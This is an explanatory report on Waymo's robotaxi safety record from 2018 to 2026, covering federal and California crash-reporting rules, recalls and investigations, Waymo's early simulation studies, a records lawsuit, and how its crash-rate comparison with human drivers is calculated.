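# Waymo's Safety Record: Crashes, Recalls and Public Reporting, 2018 to 2026

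## How driverless crashes and defects are reported in the United States

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States that carries paying passengers in cars with no human driver. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called an automated driving system (ADS), and Waymo calls its own the Waymo Driver. A car in difficulty can send a request for advice to a person elsewhere, which is known as remote assistance, but that person does not steer the car. Waymo also sets its cars' operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather and times in which they may drive alone.

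Waymo sold its first rides in December 2018, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the general public. California's utilities regulator let Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour in August 2023, and Waymo dropped its waiting list there in June 2024. It opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024 and started in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando followed in February 2026, bringing the total to ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. On 1 September 2026 Waymo took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa and put its total at 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas that day.

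Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that the fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in June, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. El Español's headline, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), gives 50 million miles a quarter, which is slightly less per week. Waymo finished its first million miles without a human driver in early 2023 and now drives that far in about two days.

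Every crash rate in this subject is calculated by dividing crashes by miles driven. The usual unit is the rider-only mile, a mile with no human driver in the car, and Waymo reports 271.3 million of them through June 2026. Despite the name, they include miles driven by empty cars on their way to a pickup. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. The total covers only five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo uses this total to compare its cars with human drivers, so the comparison leaves out the cities that opened in 2026.

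### The Standing General Order

An automated driving system needs no federal approval before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, acts afterwards, when a vehicle or a piece of equipment looks defective, so it needs to know about crashes. It gets this information mainly through Standing General Order 2021-01, first issued in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, 106 of them in May 2026. It also covers driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, where a human must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), the insurers' research body, called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

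NHTSA's current *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A Waymo can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision, or if somebody alleges that it did. The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice, which can come from a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has checked the facts. A crash is reportable only if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. These rules apply regardless of fault.

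NHTSA signed the third amendment on 24 April 2025 and put it into force on 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, recalls public speculation early in the new administration that the agency would repeal the order altogether. Instead NHTSA kept the structure and eased the duties. Set beside the version that NHTSA issued in April 2023, the changes for a company like Waymo are these:

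| Event | April 2023 version | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within one day if the person was hurt or struck, rode a damaged vehicle, or allegedly influenced the driving | Within five days, only if a vehicle in the crash struck the person |
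| Airbag deployment or tow-away, with none of the above | Within five days | Within five days |
| Any other ADS crash | Monthly, however small the damage | Monthly, if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| New information | Monthly update on any reported crash | Monthly update on five-day reports only, for nine listed fields |
| Month without crashes | A filing to confirm it | No filing |
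| Two companies, one crash | Both report | One report, unless the other company has materially different information |

Monthly reports are due on the fifteenth of the month after the company receives notice of a crash. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The $1,000 threshold is the change that matters most for counting crashes. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it designed the threshold to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. After reading thousands of reports since 2021, its staff had concluded that minor "fender bender" cases rarely lead to further action. They acknowledged that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, for example by stopping somewhere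 no human would, and said they would rely on more severe cases, consumer complaints and news reports to identify such problems. This is a reasonable trade-off for an agency looking for defects, but it makes years harder to compare, because the raw number of reports should drop after June 2025 even if the cars drive exactly as before. Waymo (2025) noted the change in the release notes to its own crash data, and for that release it used separate NHTSA files for the old and new rules.

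A smaller gap concerns crashes with minor injuries. Waymo tells readers of its safety data that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the order is narrower. If another car hits a Waymo, the damage is less than $1,000 and someone complains of a sore neck but does not go to hospital, the order does not require a report. Such crashes are presumably few and the injuries slight, and Waymo may report them anyway. But they are borderline cases of the any-injury-reported crash, one of the categories Waymo uses to compare itself with human drivers.

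NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them monthly. A company may ask to withhold only three fields as confidential business information: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. In the 2023 version, the first field covered hardware and software versions. To withhold part of a narrative, the company must bracket the exact words and send NHTSA a letter of justification and a certificate. The agency can refuse the request. Readers need the narrative most because the rest of the form is mostly coded entries, and two very different crashes can have the same codes.

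NHTSA cautions on its data page that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies filed driver-assistance crashes as ADS crashes and vice versa. An updated report also has to repeat everything in the original, so anyone who counts every version will count some crashes twice.

NHTSA has not changed the order since. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it needs clearance to collect the information, and its three-year clearance dated from March 2023, so it had to apply again in 2026. It received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order but asked for changes. NHTSA grouped comments from Consumer Reports (2026), the IIHS and others under concerns about redaction and about checking that the public reports are accurate and complete. In May the agency said it would keep the order unchanged. It expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year from 67 companies,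 each taking around two hours to prepare. The order expires three years after its April 2025 signing, and NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulation.

NHTSA declined commenters' requests to add fleet mileage, near-miss reports and independent verification to the order. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism that it does not currently run to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The public therefore has a federal count of Waymo's crashes but not of its miles, and anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source, usually Waymo.

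### State and police records

California also has its own reporting rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits companies need to test automated cars and deploy them to the public, and it can suspend those permits. Under the rules in force in 2025, a company testing automated cars had to send the DMV a report within ten days of any crash that caused injury, death or any amount of property damage. The DMV posts these reports online, each with a short description of the crash. The requirement was part of the state's testing rules, however, so it was less clear how it applied once the same cars were carrying paying passengers under a deployment permit.

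A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides who may charge for rides. In August 2026 it approved a wider Waymo service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and new service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The commission also collects data on trips and miles, which Hubbard used to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. Arizona has no comparable public collection, although Waymo has driven more rider-only miles in Phoenix than in any other metropolitan area. One stated principle of NHTSA's automated-vehicle policy is to replace what the agency calls an onerous patchwork of state laws.

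Police reports are the oldest and least complete record of crashes. Officers write one when somebody calls them and the crash seems serious enough, so many crashes have no police report. Waymo cites NHTSA's estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's safety page gives 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another. Police reports include far fewer minor crashes than reports under the federal order do. In its first million rider-only miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that human drivers would typically report to the police.

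Police reports matter much more for the worst crashes, because Waymo counts a crash as serious injury or worse only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. It has to obtain these reports through public records requests. If a report has not arrived by publication, Waymo lists the crash as unknown.

### One minor crash, followed through

Suppose that on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, an empty Waymo is waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver hits its rear bumper at walking pace. The repair will cost $700, and nobody feels any pain.

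The car's sensors alert Waymo to the bump at once. The five-day rule does not apply, because nobody has died or gone to hospital, no airbag has opened, and both cars drive away. The monthly rule does not apply either, because the damage is under $1,000, there was a second vehicle, and the Waymo hit nothing, so NHTSA gets no report. Two years earlier it would have received one by 15 October. The police probably have no record, because nobody had a reason to call them. The most likely public record is a DMV collision report, if the state's ten-day rule covers cars in commercial service. An insurer may hold a claim file that is not public.

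Small changes in the facts change what Waymo must report. If the Waymo scrapes a parked van and does the same $700 of damage, Waymo must file a monthly report with NHTSA by 15 October because its car struck another vehicle. If the driver who bumped the Waymo calls to say that an ambulance took him to hospital with neck pain, Waymo has five calendar days from that call to report the crash. If he stayed at home with the neck pain and the repair bill is $1,200, Waymo includes the crash in a monthly report with a minor injury and adds it to its any-injury-reported crashes, even though its car was standing still.

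Under the 2023 version of NHTSA's reporting order, Waymo had to report a crash within one day if a cyclist wobbled in front of its car, the car braked, and another vehicle hit it from behind. This applied even if no vehicle touched the cyclist, because someone could allege that she had influenced the driving. The current version treats the same crash only as a rear-end collision, and Waymo does not have to report it if the damage is $700.

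### Investigations and recalls

Several similar minor crashes may prompt a federal investigation even though one would not. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reads the crash reports alongside consumer complaints, police reports and news stories, and it can question a company before opening a formal investigation. The first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation. The agency posts a short notice describing the suspected defect, the number of vehicles that might have it and the incidents that prompted the inquiry, then sends the company a long list of questions. At this stage it can demand mileage, which the crash reports leave out. If the answers do not settle the matter, NHTSA may move to an engineering analysis, in which it does its own testing and looks more closely at how often the problem occurs and how severe the consequences are. It can then ask the company to recall the vehicles.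 If the company refuses, the agency can make an initial decision that a defect exists, hold a public meeting and then order a recall, which the company may contest in court. Few cases get that far because companies usually file a recall themselves, often while the investigation is still open.

NHTSA opens an investigation to examine a possible defect, and it can close the investigation without finding one. The number of vehicles in the notice is generally the size of the fleet that shares the suspect design, not the number of malfunctions.

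Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, whether or not any crash met the reporting thresholds. A company that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners and provide a free remedy. Within five working days of that decision, it must file a recall report, also called a Part 573 report after the federal regulation that governs it. The report includes the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, a chronology of how the company found it, and the remedy. The chronology is often the most useful part for readers outside the company because it can include incidents and dates that appear nowhere else.

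A manufacturer must recall a vehicle or equipment with a safety defect, however the repair is delivered. For most of the law's history, this meant cars going back to a dealer. NHTSA's order defines motor vehicle equipment to include the software of an automated driving system, and a company that develops such equipment is a manufacturer even if another firm built the car. Waymo therefore has to issue a recall if a flaw in the Waymo Driver creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, and the remedy will normally be new software. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can update the whole fleet itself, sometimes before it has filed the recall report, so thousands of robotaxis can be under recall and still be carrying passengers. If the fix is not ready, the company can limit the conditions in which its cars operate in the meantime, for instance by keeping them off a certain type of road.

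Some in the industry dislike the word "recall" for software updates. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained in 2023 that it was the wrong word for an update sent over the air. The objection has some merit in plain English, but a recall, unlike a software release note, obliges the company to state publicly that its product had a safety defect and lets NHTSA check the remedy. If the agency doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query, which is an investigation of the earlier recall, and that can lead to a second recall for the same fault.

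The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that operates outside this process. It is best known for investigating plane crashes, but it also investigates a small number of road cases that it thinks have wider lessons. It cannot fine a company or order a recall. It usually publishes a preliminary report of the facts within weeks, but may take a year or two to determine the probable cause and make recommendations. The NTSB investigated the death of a pedestrian whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, and in 2026 it began investigating Waymo's conduct around school buses.

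The NTSB gathers its own evidence, but crash reports and recall filings start with the company's own account, which can omit important facts. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

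## What Waymo disclosed before reporting was required, 2018 to 2021

For the years before the Standing General Order, the record of Waymo's crashes outside California is largely what the company chose to publish. The figures come from Chrysler minivans, most with an employee in the driver's seat, running software that Waymo has since replaced, so they do not describe the cars on the road in 2026. The period still matters because during it Waymo began to base safety arguments on simulation, estimating what its software would have done in crashes where a human was driving.

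### Two crashes in 2018

On Friday 4 May 2018 a Honda sedan ran a red light in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, swerved to miss a car that had the green, crossed into the oncoming lanes and hit a Waymo minivan. The person in the Waymo's driver's seat had minor injuries. Uber's fatal crash in nearby Tempe had happened less than two months earlier, so it mattered whether a person or the software had been driving the van. A police detective first said that the van was in autonomous mode and "in the wrong place at the wrong time", according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo Self-Driving Vehicle Involved In Accident In Chandler* (2018). The next day he corrected himself, and the Associated Press (2018) reported that the van had been in manual mode, slowing for the light, and that police had cited the Honda's driver. Waymo released the van's video and also stressed that the van had been in manual mode.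 Because a person was driving, the crash is not evidence for or against Waymo's software.

The Mountain View crash is harder to classify because the software and a human each drove for part of it. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took control and steered into the right-hand lane, where a motorcyclist doing about 28 mph had just pulled out to overtake. The motorcycle and the van's right rear corner collided, and the rider went to hospital. Waymo gave this account on the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) and ticked the box for "conventional mode". Because the software had been driving until moments before the impact, Waymo would almost certainly have to report the same collision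 to NHTSA today as a crash involving an automated driving system.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, apologised in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) and wrote that the software would have avoided the collision. He said a simulation showed the software slowing the car and moving it slightly to one side within its lane.

A van that stayed in the middle lane would not have hit a motorcycle in the right-hand lane, so that part of the claim hardly needs a simulation. Whether braking and a small nudge would also have kept the van clear of the merging car depends on what the car's driver did next, and Krafcik's post did not include the simulation or its assumptions. *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) commented, "Of course it would have." The sarcasm was fair given the missing evidence, although Waymo was probably right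 about the crash.

### The Phoenix record and the replayed takeovers

Until 2020, Waymo's main public safety document was a self-assessment first issued in October 2017, when federal guidance invited companies to describe how they designed and tested automated cars. These self-assessments were voluntary, and no regulator approved them. Waymo explained its methods in its self-assessment but did not give a crash rate.

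In October 2020 Waymo published two papers that disclosed more. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) described how the company decides that a version of its software is ready for the road. They argued that neither simulation nor driving alone could support that decision. One of Waymo's methods combines the two. A car drives on public roads with a human supervisor, and Waymo simulates only the moments when the supervisor took over.

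*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area during 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles they drove without one between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars drove only on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, and not in heavy rain or dust storms. The paper excludes supervised miles from 2020 because the pandemic had changed the traffic. It counts every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked car, and adds every contact that simulation predicted would have happened if the operator had not intervened.

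The replay starts the instant before the takeover. Waymo gives the software the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with its recorded sensor data, and simulates the next few seconds of driving. It then checks whether the simulated car overlaps another road user, whose path comes from the real recording. If it doesn't, Waymo records no contact. An overlap doesn't necessarily mean there would have been a crash, because the other person was reacting to what the operator did and might have reacted differently to the software. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the operator saw no need to and kept going. The car behind also kept going, so in the replay it drives through the slowing Waymo.

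When a simulation showed contact after a takeover, Waymo replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how a human would respond, including a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers ended without simulated contact.

Waymo ran the replays on the software version that was in the car at the time. Newer software would have scored better, but engineers had used those events to improve it.

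Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts in total. They classed two actual collisions as simulated because the operator had taken over and reduced the impact, which would have been worse with the software alone.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist into a stationary Waymo | 1 | 2 |
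| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Schwall and colleagues expected no severe or life-threatening injury from any of the 47 collisions. Eight set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, or would have, and in all eight another driver had broken a traffic rule. The Waymo never left the road, hit a fixed object, or struck a pedestrian or cyclist.

Nearly all the rear-end collisions actually happened, since an operator can do little about a car coming from behind. In nearly all the angled ones, the operator saw the danger and took over, so the collision happened only in a simulation of what the car would have done alone. These include some of the most severe collisions. In the worst, another driver turned left across the Waymo's path, and the software braked but slowed the car by only 12 mph before the simulated impact. In four others, a car tried to pass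 on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. Each time the operator took over, and in simulation the software turned into the passing car. Counting only the actual collisions would therefore make the software look safer than it was, and Waymo deserves credit for publishing the simulated ones too.

The replays are still estimates. Waymo's model gives one response to each situation, but real people vary, so some of the simulated crashes might never have happened. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a replay without contact might also have ended in a crash if the other driver had been looking at a phone. They also had to make judgements case by case. In the simulated head-on crash, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. They assumed that this driver was too drunk or tired to react, so in the replay the other car hit the stopped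 Waymo at 29 mph. The behaviour models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the cases with different assumptions.

The 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor crashes but, according to the paper, not enough to draw meaningful conclusions about severe ones. The 65,000 driverless miles support even less, because they included only one crash, in September 2020, when another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down. That works out to about 15 crashes per million miles, but the rate would have been zero if the other driver had braked in time.

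The paper also lacks a usable comparison with human drivers. Waymo's count includes trivial bumps, so comparing it with police-reported crashes would make the cars look worse than they were. The authors said their frequencies compared favourably with those in studies that record ordinary people's driving, but they gave no figures and warned that valid comparisons are difficult. Waymo began publishing crash rates against a human benchmark only in 2023.

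### The fatal crashes of Chandler

Because 6.1 million miles were too few to assess the risk of fatal crashes, Waymo turned to simulation in March 2021. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and simulated the Waymo software in the drivers' place.

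They found 107 such crashes and obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed how each vehicle had moved. The researchers then excluded parties the software could not replace, mainly motorcyclists and pedestrians, and vehicles on roads that were too fast for Waymo's service or missing from its maps. That left 72 crashes, which gave 91 simulations because the software could take each role in turn when two cars collided. In 52 simulations it replaced the "initiator", who made the first unexpected move, and in 39 the "responder", who had to react. The labels do not assign legal fault.

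Software that keeps to the speed limit would reach a junction later than the speeding human it replaced, and would miss the crash by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore timed the simulated Waymo so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and started it far enough back that it had not yet detected the other vehicle. The other party never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

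In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82 percent), 20 of them without hard braking or sharp steering. It crashed less severely in four more, all involving a vehicle turning left across its path. The estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 29 to 12 percent in one of these four and from 48 to 37 percent in another. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crashes.

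The perfect score is the less informative result. The human initiators had run red lights, turned into gaps that were too small or drifted out of their lanes, and a program that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not repeat those mistakes. A driverless car may cause crashes in ways that human drivers do not, and records of human crashes contain no examples of these, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Waymo's later recalls concern faults of that kind.

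The 82 percent is better evidence of the software's abilities, but it does not show whether the software beats a typical driver. In every case in the sample, a human failed to prevent a death. Drivers who met the same red-light runner and braked in time do not appear in the records, so the human score is zero by construction. A comparison with a typical driver would require knowing how often an attentive person avoids the same crash, which Scanlon and colleagues left for later work. By 2022 Waymo was comparing its software with a reference model of driver behaviour in its routine tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix that Waymo used for this. Waymo also used the replayed takeovers to check that the scenarios covered what its cars had met on the road.

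Scanlon and colleagues also listed weaknesses in the simulations, which relied on police files, left out most of the surrounding traffic that might have blocked the car's view, and assumed average sensor performance. Some of the crashes were avoided by small margins. They cautioned against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

Waymo's public presentation was less careful. Its *Replaying real life* (2021) gave "94% of crashes involve human error" as the company's reason for expecting to improve road safety. Five months earlier, Schwall and colleagues had warned that such statistics may inflate expectations, since automated cars will share the road with human drivers, some of whose errors are unavoidable.

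### The California permit documents

Waymo had volunteered a good deal of information about Phoenix, but in January 2022 it went to court to keep part of its California file private. The file contained its early 2021 application for a permit to deploy automated cars on public streets and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions. A requester who was never publicly identified had asked for the file under the state's public records law. The DMV let Waymo redact what it considered trade secrets. The requester objected to some of the redactions, and Waymo agreed to remove a few. The DMV then told Waymo it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise.

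According to *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a Los Angeles Times report carried by Government Technology, the hidden material described crashes, how Waymo handles emergencies, what it would do if a car drove itself somewhere it should not, and how well the cars cope with San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills. Some of the DMV's questions were blacked out entirely.

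Waymo argued that rivals would profit from the details and that disclosure would have "a chilling effect across the industry", discouraging other companies from investing in California. The DMV already published collision reports like the one from Mountain View, and Waymo's objection on crashes concerned its own analysis of them. In a passage quoted by Automotive Fleet, it said that publishing how it analyses collisions could give competitors "strategic insight", including into possible technical fixes. Waymo had a real commercial interest in keeping this analysis private, but it is also the part of a crash file from which an outsider would learn most.

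No one argued against Waymo in court. The DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose Waymo's request, and the person who had requested the records never appeared. The case for disclosure rested on the records law, which calls access to information about public business a "fundamental and necessary right". Kennedy, writing for a University of Richmond law journal, noted that no company may deploy automated cars in California until the DMV has approved its application. The public therefore had an obvious interest in what the DMV read before approving an application.

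On 22 February 2022, the judge in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles*, in Sacramento County Superior Court, granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Waymo had explained its redactions in detail and that nobody had offered evidence of fraud, which would have defeated the trade-secret privilege. She thought Waymo was very likely to win the full case. She also saw no harm to the requester from waiting, since no one had told the court of any urgency.

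The ruling came from a California trial court and did not bind other courts, though some coverage treated it as a possible precedent for keeping safety information secret. The hearing was also uncontested, which made it a poor test of the arguments, and the injunction was only preliminary. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) noted that a court could still decide after further proceedings that the documents were not trade secrets and had to be released.

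## Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with human drivers

Waymo's early papers had no usable comparison with human drivers. The company now publishes one on its Safety Impact data hub, which went online on 5 September 2024, and updates it about every three months. Waymo divides the crashes it has reported to NHTSA by its rider-only miles and compares the result with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. In the version online in late November 2026, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. All these figures include crashes regardless of who caused them.

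Waymo researchers wrote the papers behind the hub. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2024) calculates the human crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares Waymo's record through October 2023 with those rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extends the comparison to 56.7 million miles and splits the crashes into eleven types. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) shows how to adjust the human rate for the parts of a city where Waymo drives most.

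The early results depended on very few crashes. In their abstract, Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for humans, a reduction of 85 percent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison of driverless and human crashes, gives that reduction as 80 percent. The two figures differ by about one crash. Three crashes in 7.14 million miles come to roughly 0.4 per million, and four come to 0.56, which is 80 percent below 2.80.

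### Which crashes Waymo counts

Waymo starts with the crashes it reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order and removes those that a police database would not attribute to its car. It removes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, as when the car brakes and two other vehicles collide behind it, and crashes in which the Waymo was in park in a marked bay or within 18 inches of the kerb. Police databases leave out vehicles that nobody hit and treat parked cars as fixed objects, so keeping these crashes would inflate Waymo's count relative to the human one. Waymo still counts a crash if its car stops in a traffic lane and another car hits it.

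This filter is fair if Waymos provoke collisions between other people no more often than human drivers do. Police data cannot show whether this is true, because they omit the human drivers who provoke such collisions.

An injury crash is one in which anyone was allegedly hurt, whether in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. Waymo at first skipped reports that listed the severity as "unknown". In October 2024, after two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company about its data, it began reading the narratives in those reports too. This added eight crashes to the injury count. In one, a minibike rider fell off and the bike tumbled into the Waymo's lane. The fall caused the injury, but Waymo included the crash because human crash records would have counted it.

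Waymo has also withdrawn two comparisons. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from the main page, though not from the download files, because California's police forces record crashes without injuries inconsistently. Three months later it announced the end of its comparison for all crashes, because NHTSA's $1,000 threshold had made the count of small bumps impossible to match with any human data. Minor bumps are weak evidence about safety. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But removing police-reported crashes also took one of Waymo's weaker results off the page. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Waymo's police-reported crash rate at 7.1 million miles was 55 percent below the human rate, compared with 80 percent for injury crashes.

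### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers used police records of 2022 crashes in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa (Phoenix) counties, where its cars operated. They included only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Their mileage figures came from government traffic data, which estimate the distance people drive from each road's length and daily traffic. Waymo later built a benchmark for Austin in the same way from Texas records, and then added Atlanta.

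The benchmark is several years older than most of the driving it is compared with. Waymo drove 220.6 million rider-only miles through March 2026, and the next three months account for nearly a fifth of its total through June. If human drivers have become safer since 2022, the benchmark crash rate is too high.

Waymo's crash rate counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, and the human rate has to be calculated the same way. It is easy to get this wrong because official statistics usually count crashes, not the vehicles in them. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

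Comparing a fleet's crash rate with human crashes per mile, instead of crashed vehicles per mile, produces a large error. In 2022, police across the United States recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet whose cars crashed 2.5 times per million miles would wrongly look worse than human drivers when compared with the first rate, but better when fairly compared with the second.

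Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 raises it by 47 percent, from about 2.56 to 3.77, and increases Waymo's reduction from 74 percent to 82. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo's own count includes injuries that never reached the police. But Waymo applies the same national estimate to every city, and it acknowledges that underreporting may differ between localities and that it has no straightforward way to put a margin of error on the estimate. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Humans probably fail to report some of those too, so the omission should make Waymo's reductions on these two outcomes look smaller than they are.

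The last adjustment concerns location. Robotaxis go where riders want to go, which tends to be dense and commercial, and human drivers crash more often per mile in such places. Chen and colleagues divided each county into cells of about half a square mile and calculated the human crash rate in each one. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo drove there:

benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

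Waymo's crash rate should be compared with the rate for people driving in the same places. In a hypothetical city, people crash 10 times per million miles downtown and twice per million miles in the suburbs. If they do 20 percent of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, their average is 3.6 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 60 percent of its driving downtown, the human rate to use is 6.8, the average for people who split their driving the same way.

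With Waymo's 21.9 million miles through June 2024, the reweighting multiplied the human rates as follows:

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or worse | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The adjustment does not always favour Waymo. When its driverless service in San Francisco was small and mostly confined to the Sunset, a quieter district in the southwest, the multiplier was below 1. It rose as the cars moved into the crowded northeast. The multiplier for the old minivan fleet in Chandler was 1.01, which made almost no difference.

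The traffic data lack road-by-road counts for many local streets, but the crash records include crashes on those streets, so a cell with many local streets may seem more dangerous than it is. Chen and colleagues chose fairly large cells partly for this reason, and they caution that large cells blur real differences in risk.

The reweighting that Waymo adopted in October 2024 raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Together with the correction for unreported crashes, it nearly doubled the rate based on police records alone. If the same proportions hold in 2026, the human benchmark without either adjustment would be about 2.0, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about two thirds lower.

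### From rates to crashes avoided

Waymo's hub lists results as numbers of crashes avoided, which anyone can reproduce. Waymo's vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 over 271.3 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have 3.77 per million miles, or about 1,023 if they drove the same distance in the same places. The difference is the 841 fewer crashes that Waymo announced, a reduction of 82 percent.

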